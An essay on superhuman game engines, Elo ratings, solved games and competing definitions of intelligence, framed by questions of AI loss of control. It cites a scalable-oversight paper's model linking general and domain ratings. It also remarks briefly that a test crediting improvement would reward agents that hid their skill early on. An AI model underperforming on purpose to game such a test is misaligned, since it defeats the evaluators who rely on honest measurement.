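# Domain-relative definitions of intelligence and superhuman performance in games

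## Games, engines and ratings

A game engine is a program that chooses moves in a game. The strongest chess engines play far better than any person, and they run on ordinary phones. In February 2025, the podcaster Joe Rogan asked Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked chess player, whether he could beat his phone at its highest level, and Carlsen answered, "No, no chance" (Onmanorama, 2025). People don't fear the engine on a phone, though, because it can only play chess and the phone's owner can close the app even when the engine is winning.

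Writers on AI risk often cite chess engines because they indisputably outperform people at something people regard as a test of thought. Some argue that people could not keep control of a machine with a similar lead in the wider world, just as Magnus Carlsen could not beat a chess engine on his phone. *Loss of control* means a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or redirect an AI system whose actions matter to them. Carlsen would lose the game and still be nowhere near that state. How much people can learn about control from a chess result therefore depends first on what a game is and what it means to be better at one.

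### What a game fixes

The rules of a game specify in advance which actions are legal, what each player knows, when play ends and how the result is scored. Few tasks outside games are defined so completely. In chess, for example, a player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, and both players see the whole board. Play ends at checkmate, resignation or a draw, and a win scores one point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing.

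AI researchers took up games largely for this reason. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950), a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, thought chess an ideal problem to start with because its permitted moves and its goal are sharply defined and it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. He also had a philosophical motive: people generally suppose that skilful chess requires thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that thinking can be mechanical or to narrow what they mean by the word. Shannon thought the chess machine itself might have no practical use, but he hoped its methods would carry over to routing telephone calls, translating languages and making strategic decisions in simplified military operations.

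Games also make progress easy to measure, since programs can play each other or play people, and the rules determine who won. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, contrasts games with preparing a meal or falling in love, where the goals and rules are mostly implicit. He recalls that in 1965 the Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence. Geneticists use this fruit fly to study heredity in general because its generations are short, and AI researchers hoped to use chess to study intelligence in the same way.

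That hope was always open to doubt, because the narrow scope that makes a game convenient to study also lets a program succeed at it without any other ability. Plaat observes that spectators easily forget this. When a machine does something that would require brilliance in a person, they assume that it will do well at other things, because a brilliant person would.

A *domain* is a bounded set of tasks, such as chess or Go, with its own permitted actions and measure of success. (Go is an East Asian board game in which two players place stones to surround territory.) *Narrow* ability is limited to one domain or a few, while *general* ability extends over many domains that have little in common. The most general case is artificial general intelligence, which Plaat defines as a machine's capacity to perform any intellectual task that a human can. Narrow and general ability differ in degree,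 and people's abilities also vary between domains, so that a good chess player, for example, may be poor at tennis.

General ability does not guarantee excellence in every domain. In July 2025 Carlsen played ChatGPT, a chatbot that can converse about almost any subject, and made it resign without losing a piece, according to Firstpost's *Magnus Carlsen forces ChatGPT to resign in chess game* (2025). Chatbots change quickly, so one casual game is little evidence about later ones, but it does show that a system can have broad ability without being strong at chess. The reverse is also possible, since a chess engine running on a phone would have beaten both ChatGPT and Carlsen that summer, though it could not converse at all.

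*Superhuman* means better than the best human players under stated conditions, such as a particular set of rules and time limit per move. Beating the average person, or nine people out of ten, is not enough.

### Perfect and hidden information

In chess both players know every earlier move, which game theorists call *perfect information*, and nothing after the choice of colours depends on luck. Drawing on the game theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, Shannon explained that every chess position therefore belongs to one of three classes: White can force a win whatever Black does, Black can force a win whatever White does, or each side can force at least a draw. A position's class is a fact about the game, even if nobody has a practical way to determine it. Checkers, Othello and Go are also games of perfect information. Backgammon adds dice, but no information is hidden from either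 player.

Poker is different because each player holds private cards. A player deciding whether to bet has to weigh all the hands the opponent might hold. Bets also reveal information. If a player bets heavily only on strong cards, the opponent soon learns to fold, so good players sometimes bet heavily on weak ones. A sound poker strategy therefore has to include bluffing with a certain frequency, but at random, so that the opponent cannot learn a pattern. *DeepStack* (2017), which describes a poker program of the same name, argues that games with hidden information demand more complex reasoning than games of similar size without it.

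### Solved and unsolved games

*Solving* a game means establishing its result when neither side makes a mistake. Shannon described a method for games like chess that is simple in principle: list every legal move, then every reply, and so on to the end of every line of play, mark each ending as a win, a draw or a loss, and work backwards to the starting position. The nine squares of tic-tac-toe can be filled in at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders, so a computer can check them all almost instantly and show that the game is a draw with correct play.

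Chess does not yield. With about 30 legal moves in a position, one move by White and one by Black give roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves by each side gives 1,000 multiplied by itself 40 times, or 10^120. A machine that examined one line of play every microsecond would, on Shannon's arithmetic, need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. He also considered a dictionary that lists the right move for every position. It would need about 10^43 entries, which is no more feasible. His conclusion was that a designer should aim at a skilful game and forget about a perfect one. (How engines search a small part of the possibilities and estimate the rest is the subject of a later section.)

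Researchers have solved other games with a cleverer version of the same method. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007) proved that checkers, which has 5 × 10^20 positions, is a draw if both sides play perfectly. They worked backward from the end of the game to compute the exact result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, 39 trillion in all. They also searched forward from the opening until the lines of play reached that database, skipping any line that could not affect the answer. The project began in 1989, paused for several years while computers improved, and used more than 200 processors at its peak. It produced a checkers program that cannot lose.

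"Solved" has grades, and Schaeffer and colleagues set them out:

- An *ultra-weakly* solved game has a known result but no known strategy for reaching it. Hex on large boards is an example: mathematicians know that the first player can win, and not how.
- A *weakly* solved game has a known result and a known strategy that secures it from the starting position. Checkers belongs here.
- A *strongly* solved game has a known result for every position that can arise. The African game Awari has reached this grade.

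*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023), a preprint, claims a weak solution for Othello, which has around 10^28 positions. In this solution, perfect play again leads to a draw, as expert players had predicted. Games with hidden information can also be solved. Two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker in which the rules fix the size of every bet, has about 3 × 10^14 decision points, and *Solving zero-sum extensive-form games with arbitrary payoff uncertainty models* (2019) reports that researchers weakly solved it in 2015. Chess and Go remain unsolved.

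A program can therefore be superhuman without being perfect. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, who built the checkers program Chinook, it was much stronger than all human players by 1996, but checkers was not proved to be a draw until 2007. Today's chess and Go engines are also superhuman but still make errors. People can seldom exploit these errors, and nobody has a complete way of identifying them.

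People have long confused strength with perfection. In the nineteenth century, Edgar Allan Poe examined a famous chess-playing automaton and concluded that it must conceal a human player, because it sometimes lost and a true machine would always win. He was right about the concealed player, but his argument was bad, as Shannon pointed out, because a machine that wins every game is much harder to build than one that wins some of them. Shannon added that two perfect players would hardly need to play, since they would look at the starting position and then either one would resign or they would agree to a draw.

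### The Elo rating

Short of perfection, strength is a matter of results against other players. The usual measure is the *Elo rating*, which takes its name from the Hungarian-American physicist Arpad Elo. It is a number fitted to game results so that the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score. The Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae* gives the standard rule. If *d* is a player's rating minus the opponent's rating, then

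expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If two players have equal ratings, *d* is zero and the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or one half. If a player is 100 points ahead, 10^(−100/400) is about 0.562, and the formula gives 1/1.562, or 0.640. The power of ten is exactly one tenth for a lead of 400 points and one hundredth for a lead of 800.

| Rating gap | 10^(−d/400) | Expected score of the stronger player | Points in 100 games |
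|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.562 | 0.640 | 64 to 36 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 0.909 | 91 to 9 |
| 800 | 0.01 | 0.990 | 99 to 1 |

Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' scores by ten. Plaat puts a chess beginner at around 800, a mid-level player at around 1600 and a professional at around 2400. At either of these 800-point gaps, the weaker player can expect about one point from 100 games.

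An expected score counts each draw as half a point, so it differs from the probability of winning. A player who scores 64 points in 100 games may have won 64 and lost 36, or won 28, drawn 72 and lost none. The distinction matters among very strong players because they draw often. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* notes that even a player with an advantage of 500 or 600 rating points would probably give up at least one draw in ten or twenty games.

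After a game, a player's new rating equals the old one plus K × (actual score − expected score), where K limits how much one game can change the rating. The International Chess Federation, FIDE, sets K at 10 for players who have reached 2400. If a player rated 2800 faces one rated 2700, the favourite's expected score is 0.64, so the favourite gains 3.6 points for a win and loses 1.4 for a draw or 6.4 for a loss. A player who keeps scoring better than expected gains points until the expected scores match the results.

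In practice federations depart a little from the formula. FIDE (2023) uses a table to convert rating gaps into expected scores. The table agrees with the formula at 100 points (0.64), is slightly higher at 400 points (0.92), and gives the stronger player 1.0 for any gap above 735 points. It follows a bell curve, which flattens out sooner than the formula does. FIDE also treats any gap larger than 400 points as 400 when it updates the rating of a player below 2650. These details hardly affect games between near equals, but they matter more when one side wins nearly every game, as engines usually do against people. The rating then depends on the very few points the weaker side wins.

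The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change its predictions. A rating of 2800 therefore has meaning only relative to the other players whose matches went into the calculation, and it measures only results in that one game.

### When machines passed the best players

For each of five games, the table lists when a program first surpassed the best human players, the game's approximate size, and whether anyone has solved it.

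| Game | Program and date | Approximate size | Solved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Chinook, 1994–1996 | 5 × 10^20 positions | Weakly, 2007: a draw |
| Chess | Deep Blue, 1997 | 10^47 positions | No |
| Othello | Logistello, 1997 | 10^28 positions | Weakly, 2023 (preprint): a draw |
| Go | AlphaGo, 2016 | 10^170 positions | No |
| Poker (two-player no-limit hold'em) | Libratus, 2017 | More than 10^160 decision points | No |

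The date for checkers is the least clear. Chinook took the title of man–machine world champion in 1994, but only after the reigning champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew through illness, so 1996 is the safer year. Popular accounts used to put the event decades earlier. In 1962 a program by Arthur Samuel of IBM won a single game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM had billed as one of the foremost players in the United States. In 1966 Samuel's program lost all eight of its games against the two contenders for the world championship. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* traces how the 1962 win nevertheless led to a belief that computers had become unbeatable at checkers, which magazines were still repeating in the late 1970s.

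For chess, the date is that of the first match a computer won against a reigning world champion under standard time controls, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. For Go, it is that of AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals of the day. According to Plaat, specialists in computer games had expected that result to take at least another ten years. After programs lost to professionals in a 2015 poker competition, many poker players also wrongly concluded that the threat was far off. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Noam Brown, who led the work on the poker program Libratus, recalled people telling his team that they did not believe anyone could beat top humans by the margin Libratus was then winning by.

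## What it means to be more intelligent within one domain

Match results show who plays better. Calling the better player more intelligent, even if only at chess, is a further claim, and writers on AI mean different things by it. The engine on Carlsen's phone meets only some of their criteria.

### Performance across environments

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An *agent* here is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An *environment* is whatever responds to those actions and returns a numerical reward. In chess the environment consists of the board, the rules and the opponent, and the reward can be the points scored. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, state the definition as a formula:

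Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V_μ(π), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The agent is π, and its intelligence is Υ(π). V_μ(π) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the complexity of that environment, which Legg and Hutter take to be the length in bits of the shortest program that fully describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. It halves with every extra bit, so an environment whose description is ten bits longer than another's counts 1/1,024 as much.

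Legg and Hutter let E contain every environment that a computer could simulate, and they call the result *universal intelligence*. Schaul and colleagues point out that the same formula works for a smaller set, such as a single domain of interest. If E contains only chess, then being more intelligent within the domain means scoring more points. On this reading, the phone is more intelligent at chess than Carlsen, however it finds its moves, because the formula measures only what an agent achieves.

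The universal version has two practical defects. Nobody can compute K, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. The formula also ignores the time an agent takes to act, so Shannon's method of trying every line of play would earn the highest possible score at chess, although no machine could finish it.

Schaul and colleagues therefore designed a version that researchers could run, using games as the environments. They replace K(μ) with l(μ) + log τ(μ), where l(μ) is the length of the game's description in a chosen language and τ(μ) is the computing time one game needs. If the game includes a fixed opponent, such as Deep Blue, the opponent's program counts as part of the description. Each agent gets a fixed amount of time to divide between learning and evaluation. It decides when to switch to evaluation and cannot switch back. Rewards during learning do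 not count, since a test that credited improvement would favour agents that hid their skill in the early games. The experimenter draws games at random, the simpler ones more often, and averages the agent's results. A chess engine in this test would skip the learning phase, play superbly whenever the game was chess, and score almost nothing in every other game.

How much a lead in one domain matters depends on how the domains are weighted. Suppose there are three domains, chess and two others, each scored from 0 to 1. An engine scores 0.99 at chess and 0 in the other two, while a person scores 0.01 at chess and 0.6 in each of the others.

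| Weight on chess | Weight on each other domain | Engine's total | Person's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The engine leads if chess carries more than about 38 per cent of the weight; otherwise the person leads. Their abilities are the same in every row.

As Schaul and colleagues note, infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight if the weights must add up to one. They also defend giving more weight to simple environments. Complex games greatly outnumber simple ones, so together they still count for a lot, and an agent that fails at many simple things has a doubtful claim to general intelligence. But a game's weight also depends on the language used to describe it. Tic-tac-toe takes two pages in the language of Stanford University's general game-playing competition and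 six lines in Ludi, a language made for board games. If a game's weight halves with every bit of its description, tic-tac-toe's weight will differ enormously between the two languages.

Restricting the claim to chess removes most, but not all, of this difficulty. Someone has to decide how much weight to give fast and slow games, strong and weak opponents, and the positions that engines still misjudge. In practice, the best engines are so much stronger than the best people in ordinary games that any sensible weighting ranks the engines higher.

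### Errors that an observer could predict

Two players can also be compared by whether one could ever correct the other, rather than by their average performance. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, defines an agent as *efficient* relative to a person, within a domain, if it never makes a real error that the person could systematically predict. The agent is *epistemically* efficient if the person cannot predict whether its estimates will be too high or too low. It is *instrumentally* efficient if its strategy does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy the person can think of.

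Efficiency is weaker than perfection. Even a vastly superhuman intellect might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but nobody should expect to know in advance that its estimate will be 10 per cent too high. Arbital compares this to the prices of heavily traded shares, which often turn out to be wrong even though hardly anyone can reliably predict which way they will move over the next month.

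In chess, the estimate is the engine's *evaluation*, a number for how good a position is for one side, and the choice is its move. Suppose an amateur watches an engine give up a knight for no reason she can see. If the engine is efficient relative to her, she should conclude that the sacrifice is strong or that the natural move had a hidden flaw. According to Arbital, an ordinary player should treat a modern engine this way, since it will make no mistakes that the player can recognise.

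According to Arbital, chess programs are not yet strong enough for an expert to assume that every move that looks wrong is actually good. The same engine can therefore be efficient relative to an amateur but not relative to a grandmaster with hours to think. Programs are efficient relative to all people only in very limited domains such as tic-tac-toe, where they play perfectly.

Efficiency is therefore different from winning. A grandmaster may correctly spot a poor move by the engine and still lose the game, because one correction does not make up for forty moves of weaker play. Conversely, two perfect tic-tac-toe players are efficient relative to each other, but neither ever beats the other.

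Arbital's argument for expecting sufficiently advanced agents to be efficient is that an agent should be able to use any reasoning that lets a person predict its errors, and could then correct them. This argument does not apply to chess engines, because an engine calculates in its own way and became superhuman without access to a grandmaster's way of calculating.

In a comment on the entry, one reader objected that little depends on this threshold. Discussions of AI usually concern systems that are smarter than people in some ways. The commenter argued that becoming smarter in every way would not fundamentally change the safety problem or the economic value of such systems, though it would make it harder for people to contribute anything useful. On this view, efficiency is sufficient for many interesting effects but necessary for almost none.

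A reply in the same discussion defends the concept of efficiency as a quick answer to people who predict that a very capable AI will do something foolish. If a person can see within five minutes that another plan serves the AI's goal better, the AI will probably see it too. The reply concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs. It also claims that an AI that was not efficient in any domain could not even play superhuman chess. The entry's own example counts against this claim, unless "efficient" means efficient relative to amateurs, because engines beat grandmasters who can still sometimes improve on the engines' moves. For chess, at least, the objector is right, since Carlsen loses to his phone whether or not he could have corrected one of its moves.

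### Skill and the learning of skill

A third approach is to measure how efficiently a player learned the game rather than how well they play it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, meaning how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. If two people start chess knowing equally little and practise for a hundred hours, the one who ends up stronger has shown more intelligence in this sense. Someone who has practised for ten thousand hours may beat them both but have shown less intelligence by this definition.

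Chollet, then a researcher at Google, uses this definition to explain why skill at chess is impressive in a person. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a strong player must have learned it with abilities that would also serve for other things. A program can reach the same skill without them, because its developers can "buy" skill, as Chollet puts it, by building in knowledge of the game or supplying as much training data as the task requires. His extreme case is a table that stores a vast number of situations, each with a suitable action, and handles a new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. With unlimited data, such a table could master any video game while having almost no ability to deal with anything unfamiliar.

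Chollet regards a hand-coded chess program as a record of its engineers' thinking. They worked out how to play and wrote the answer down, so he considers the program no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. He attributes the intelligence to the engineers, who could have applied the same abilities to a different problem.

He also gives a formula. Leaving out some of its detail, each task contributes

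skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average over a chosen set of tasks, weighted by how much someone values skill at each. All the quantities except skill are fractions of the length of the shortest program that performs the task well enough. *Priors* are the part of this solution that the system contains before training starts. *Experience* is the relevant new information that it receives during training. *Generalisation difficulty* is the part that remains to be found even with the help of the initial system and the simplest program that did perfectly in training.

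Suppose two learners reach the same skill, set at 1, on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.4, and both start with priors of 0.2. The first needs experience of 0.3 and scores 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, while the second needs 0.6 and scores 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. A finished chess engine that contains the whole solution from the start has priors of 1, and its experience and generalisation difficulty are both 0. By this measure its intelligence at chess is 0/1 = 0, even if it is the strongest player in the world.

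That verdict fits Deep Blue, which Chollet classes with systems that consist entirely of hard-coded knowledge. It fits later engines less well, because many of them acquired their knowledge through *self-play*, or training by playing against copies of themselves. *Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022) cites two landmarks, TD-Gammon and AlphaZero. TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in 1992, learned backgammon from self-play and surpassed the average human level. AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, later became superhuman at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. A program trained this way learns for itself how to evaluate positions, and its engineers cannot have hard-coded that knowledge because they did not have it.

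This reply refutes the claim that the only intelligence involved is the engineers'. Chollet's wider distinction still holds, however, because he separates the system that acquires a skill from the *skill program* it produces, a frozen version of what it has learned. In one of his examples, a procedure that trains neural networks to play games counts as an intelligent system, and the finished network for one game counts as a skill program. His distinction therefore allows some credit for intelligence to AlphaZero's training procedure but none to the engine it produces.

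A learning procedure counts as more intelligent if it learns more efficiently. Chollet's cautionary example is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI opened it to the public, players below champion level found reliable ways to beat it within days. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters.

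Chess also shows a weakness in the formula, which measures knowledge by the length of a program and ignores how long the program takes to run. A perfect chess player has a very short program, consisting of the rules and Shannon's instruction to try everything. By this measure, a system that starts with the rules has almost nothing left to learn, but chess is hard because nobody has time to run that program. Chollet treats computing time separately, and he offers his definition as a useful guide for research on broad abilities, not as the only valid one. It is more informative about tasks in which the learner can face unexpected situations than about a game whose rules the learner knows completely.

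### From one domain to many

Definitions of general superhuman intelligence also require breadth. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reserved the term "superintelligence" for an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, so a chess engine does not qualify. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, quote his remark that bats already interpret sonar better than people, calculators are better at arithmetic, and chess programs are better at chess. Bostrom thought that further and more profound issues arise only with machines that have enough general intelligence to replace people across the board.

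Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, supplies a name for what it is. A *savant* is a computing system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in only one or a few domains. Pocket calculators qualify, and so do programs that predict how proteins fold. Sotos illustrates the difference with a chart of twenty hypothetical domains, in which the savant exceeds human performance in two and the superintelligence in all but three. (His argument that savants deserve more concern than superintelligence belongs to a later section.)

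Ismail, an economist, tries to make the requirement precise with game theory. He considers two-player games of perfect information, including games in which both players can gain. One player *outperforms* another if its expected payoff is higher when they play the game repeatedly and swap sides each time. He calls a general-purpose program superhuman if it meets three conditions:

- It outperforms a representative human player in at least one game.
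- The human player does not outperform it in any game.
- Experts do not judge its strategy to be below the human average in any game.

A chess engine meets the first condition because it beats people at chess, but it doesn't qualify as more intelligent because people do better at other games. This definition requires fewer wins than Bostrom's, since a program that beat people at chess and matched them at every other game would qualify. But it is stricter about exceptions, because a single game in which people do better disqualifies the program.

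Ismail uses that strictness to prove that, under certain assumptions, no program can qualify. His example is the *centipede game*, in which two players take turns choosing to stop or continue. The total payoff grows as long as they continue, but each would prefer to be the one who stops. A strictly rational player, reasoning backwards from the last turn, stops at once, and both players receive little. In experiments with long games of this kind, people overwhelmingly continue at first and end up with more. Ismail then assumes that a rational human opponent is allowed to read the program's code, while the program cannot predict the human. If the program is very likely to stop at once, it does worse than ordinary people and fails the third condition. If it tends to continue, the opponent knows its strategy and can choose when to stop so that she comes out ahead, and the program fails the second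 condition. The proof depends heavily on letting the opponent read the code. Ismail acknowledges that a superhuman program remains possible if she cannot.

### Whether intelligence is one thing or many

Each of these definitions needs a list of domains, and a single score also needs weights. Whether there is a principled way to choose the weights depends partly on what intelligence is. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace many disagreements in AI research to this question. *Realists* think intelligence is a single capacity that systems have to different degrees, so researchers can rank them. Legg and Hutter's formula adds up rewards from different environments, so it depends on those environments being comparable. *Pluralists* think there are many capacities, each tied to the setting in which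 it developed, with no common measure.

Desert ants illustrate the dispute between realists and pluralists. They find their way home across featureless ground by keeping track of the distance and direction they have travelled. This method would fail in a forest full of obstacles, where an animal that steers by landmarks would do better. A realist can answer that ants and people solve the same problem of planning a path by different means. A pluralist sees "planning a path" as a description that human observers impose on both. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that if pluralism counts every strategy that lets a species survive as intelligent in its own setting, the word "intelligent" no longer distinguishes anything.

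They place comparisons such as "more intelligent at task T" between the two positions. Chess suits such comparisons unusually well. Carlsen and his phone clearly face the same problem because the rules give both the same board, legal moves and goal, whereas ants and people share no such rules.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against extending the comparison to a single scale that runs from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence. They regard "human-level" as a shifting standard, because critics stopped treating chess as a pinnacle of intellect once machines had mastered it. They also regard it as vague, because one way of weighing a system's strengths and weaknesses might give it an intelligence of 3.56, while another, about equally plausible, would give a very different number. They further object that the standard favors the tasks people happen to be good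 at, since an equally fair standard based on dolphins' abilities would rate people poorly for echolocation.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's deeper objection is that general intelligence may not be a unified phenomenon. They follow the psychologist Howard Gardner, who held that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in people. Chollet, however, reports as well established that people who do well on one intelligence test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists speak of a general factor. Even if Chollet is right, the correlation holds for people but plainly not for chess engines, so knowing that an engine plays better chess than Carlsen gives no reason to expect that it can translate a letter.

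Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this unfamiliar mixture of abilities *strange intelligence*, and they expect broader AI systems to have it too. If they are right, neither a bizarre mistake nor a brilliant result on one kind of task shows whether a system has general ability.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument has a limit, because some comparisons need no weights. In the example with three domains, a second person who scored 0.02, 0.7 and 0.7 would beat the first under every possible weighting. Bostrom's superintelligence comes close to having that kind of lead over people. The argument against a single scale is therefore a reason not to rank a chess engine above or below a person overall, and not to treat each new skill as progress along one scale. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that a system could be better than people at nearly everything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a system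 is much less likely than one with a mixed profile, but that is a prediction about how AI will develop and does not follow from the lack of a scale.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, go further and want AI researchers to give up generality as a goal. They point out that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people. Because programs that play much better are not especially hard to write, they conclude that people in general are bad at chess and don't notice because they judge skill by human standards. They see human intelligence as a set of specialised abilities that evolution shaped for survival, and a talent for acquiring related ones.

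Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk rejected an earlier statement of this view. They said that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited amounts of all three and can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, since the first is about what a brain could learn with unlimited resources and the second is about what a person can learn in a lifetime.

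Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing general intelligence with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, the ability to adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and to learn useful tasks humans cannot do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns. A specialised chess engine is superhuman at chess but fails this test because it cannot learn a second game. The proposal still has the problem of weights, since it covers only tasks with "utility", which its proponents admit they have not defined precisely.

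They also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, the mathematical result that no learning method is best for every problem. Chollet notes that the theorem gives all possible problems equal weight, while the tasks that arise in our universe are not evenly distributed. The theorem therefore does not rule out a single system that leads in everything people care about. The argument from limited resources is better, because a system that has to both predict how proteins fold and do laundry has less capacity left for proteins than one that works only on proteins.

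### From general ability to a rating in one game

For a system that does have broad abilities, it makes sense to ask how far an increase in them would improve its play at a particular game. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, propose a simple function for this. It takes a system's general Elo rating, *g*, which stands for broad competence, and returns its domain Elo rating, which measures skill at one game. The function has three parts:

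- If *g* is at most g₁, the domain rating stays at a floor.
- If *g* lies between g₁ and g₂, the domain rating equals the floor + α × (g − g₁).
- If *g* is at least g₂, the domain rating stays at a ceiling.

The slope α is the number of domain points gained for each additional general point, and equals (ceiling − floor)/(g₂ − g₁). The floor covers players who lack the minimum ability the game requires, such as toddlers at chess. The ceiling covers games in which more intelligence eventually stops helping, such as tic-tac-toe, where two superintelligent players would always draw.

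Suppose a game has a floor of 400 and a ceiling of 2000, g₁ is 1000, and g₂ is 1800. The slope is then 1600/800 = 2.

| General ratings of two systems | Their ratings in the game | Expected score of the more general system |
|---|---|---|
| 800 and 900 | 400 and 400 | 0.50 |
| 1200 and 1300 | 800 and 1000 | 0.76 |
| 2300 and 2400 | 2000 and 2000 | 0.50 |

The general lead is 100 points in every row. It gives no advantage in the game at either end, but in the middle the slope doubles it to 200 points. With a slope of one half, the same lead would shrink to 50 points in the game, for an expected score of 0.57. Engels and colleagues say the straight middle section is a simplification, and the real relationship may curve.

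A chess engine does not fall on any such line. Its general ability is at or near the bottom of the scale, where the function predicts that it would play like a toddler, yet it beats the world's best player. The function describes *transfer*, which is using ability gained in one domain to perform well in another, and the engine's skill did not come from transfer. For the same reason, one cannot infer a high general rating from a high chess rating without knowing how the player learned chess. Even for a system on the line, one can infer from a chess rating at the ceiling only that its general rating is at least g₂. A general rating also presupposes the single scale that Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject.

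## How engines and human players are compared

Showing that a program is superhuman at a game requires comparing it with human players, even if the program has no place on a general scale of intelligence. The simplest comparison is a match, but top chess players now have little reason to play engines on equal terms, so claims about current engines are based mostly on ratings and the quality of individual moves.

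### Matches against champions

In February 1996 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played six games against IBM's Deep Blue in Philadelphia. He lost the first game but won the match 4–2. IBM's engineers strengthened the machine, and it played Kasparov in a six-game rematch in New York in May 1997, at standard tournament time limits. Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second, and the next three were draws. In the last game Kasparov allowed a well-known knight sacrifice and resigned after 19 moves, so Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½.

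The dispute was about the second game, in which Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns and instead made a quiet move that left Kasparov without counterplay. Kasparov did not believe a computer would choose that move, hinted that a strong human player had intervened, and asked to see the machine's records. IBM denied any interference, published the records after the match, and retired Deep Blue without giving Kasparov a rematch. Nobody has produced evidence of cheating. Analysts found that Kasparov had resigned the second game in a position he could probably have drawn, and a draw would have tied the match at 3–3.

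The conditions also helped IBM, though they were within the rules. Its team could study Kasparov's published games, had grandmaster advisers, and could adjust the program between games, while Kasparov had seen no games by the 1997 machine. Deep Blue's score of 3½ out of 6 corresponds to a lead of only about 58 rating points, and six games are too few to establish even that. Deep Blue had shown that a computer could beat the world champion in a short match, but it was still unclear which of the two was stronger. Later matches gave clearer results. In 2005 the chess computer Hydra beat Michael Adams, then ranked seventh in the world, by 5½–½, and in 2006 the commercial program Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik, the reigning champion, 4–2.

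AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016 was less close, with AlphaGo winning four of the five games. That score corresponds to a lead of about 240 rating points, though this estimate again rests on very few games. To prepare, Lee could study only five official games, which AlphaGo had won against the European champion, Fan Hui, the previous October, and DeepMind had improved the program since then.

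In the second game of its match against Lee in Seoul, AlphaGo played on the fifth line from the edge a kind of move that Go players learn to make only on the third or fourth. David Silver, who led the project, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. Kasparov had suspected human involvement for the opposite reason, because a move seemed too good for a machine. AlphaGo won the second game and lost only the fourth. In 2017 it also beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, answering the objection that it had beaten only a champion past his peak.

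The result of even a long match applies only to the time limits and hardware used. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang Defends Humanity Against Leela Chess Zero* describes 44 games played in 2018 between an early version of Leela and Andrew Tang, a grandmaster known for very fast play. The engine had learned chess by self-play and ran on a single consumer graphics card.

| Time for each player | Games | Tang's wins | Draws | Tang's points |
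|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 minute | 8 | 0 | 3 | 1½ |
| Tang's choice, mostly 15 seconds | 30 | 1 | 3 | 2½ |

Tang scored 4 points out of 44, exactly what the Elo formula predicts for a player rated 400 points below his opponent, but he scored all of them in the fastest games. In the three one-minute draws he set up a *fortress*, a defensive position that the side with more material cannot break. His only win came after Leela spent less than a tenth of a second on a move and lost its queen to a simple tactic. Lichess estimated that a quarter of a second would have been enough to avoid the mistake.

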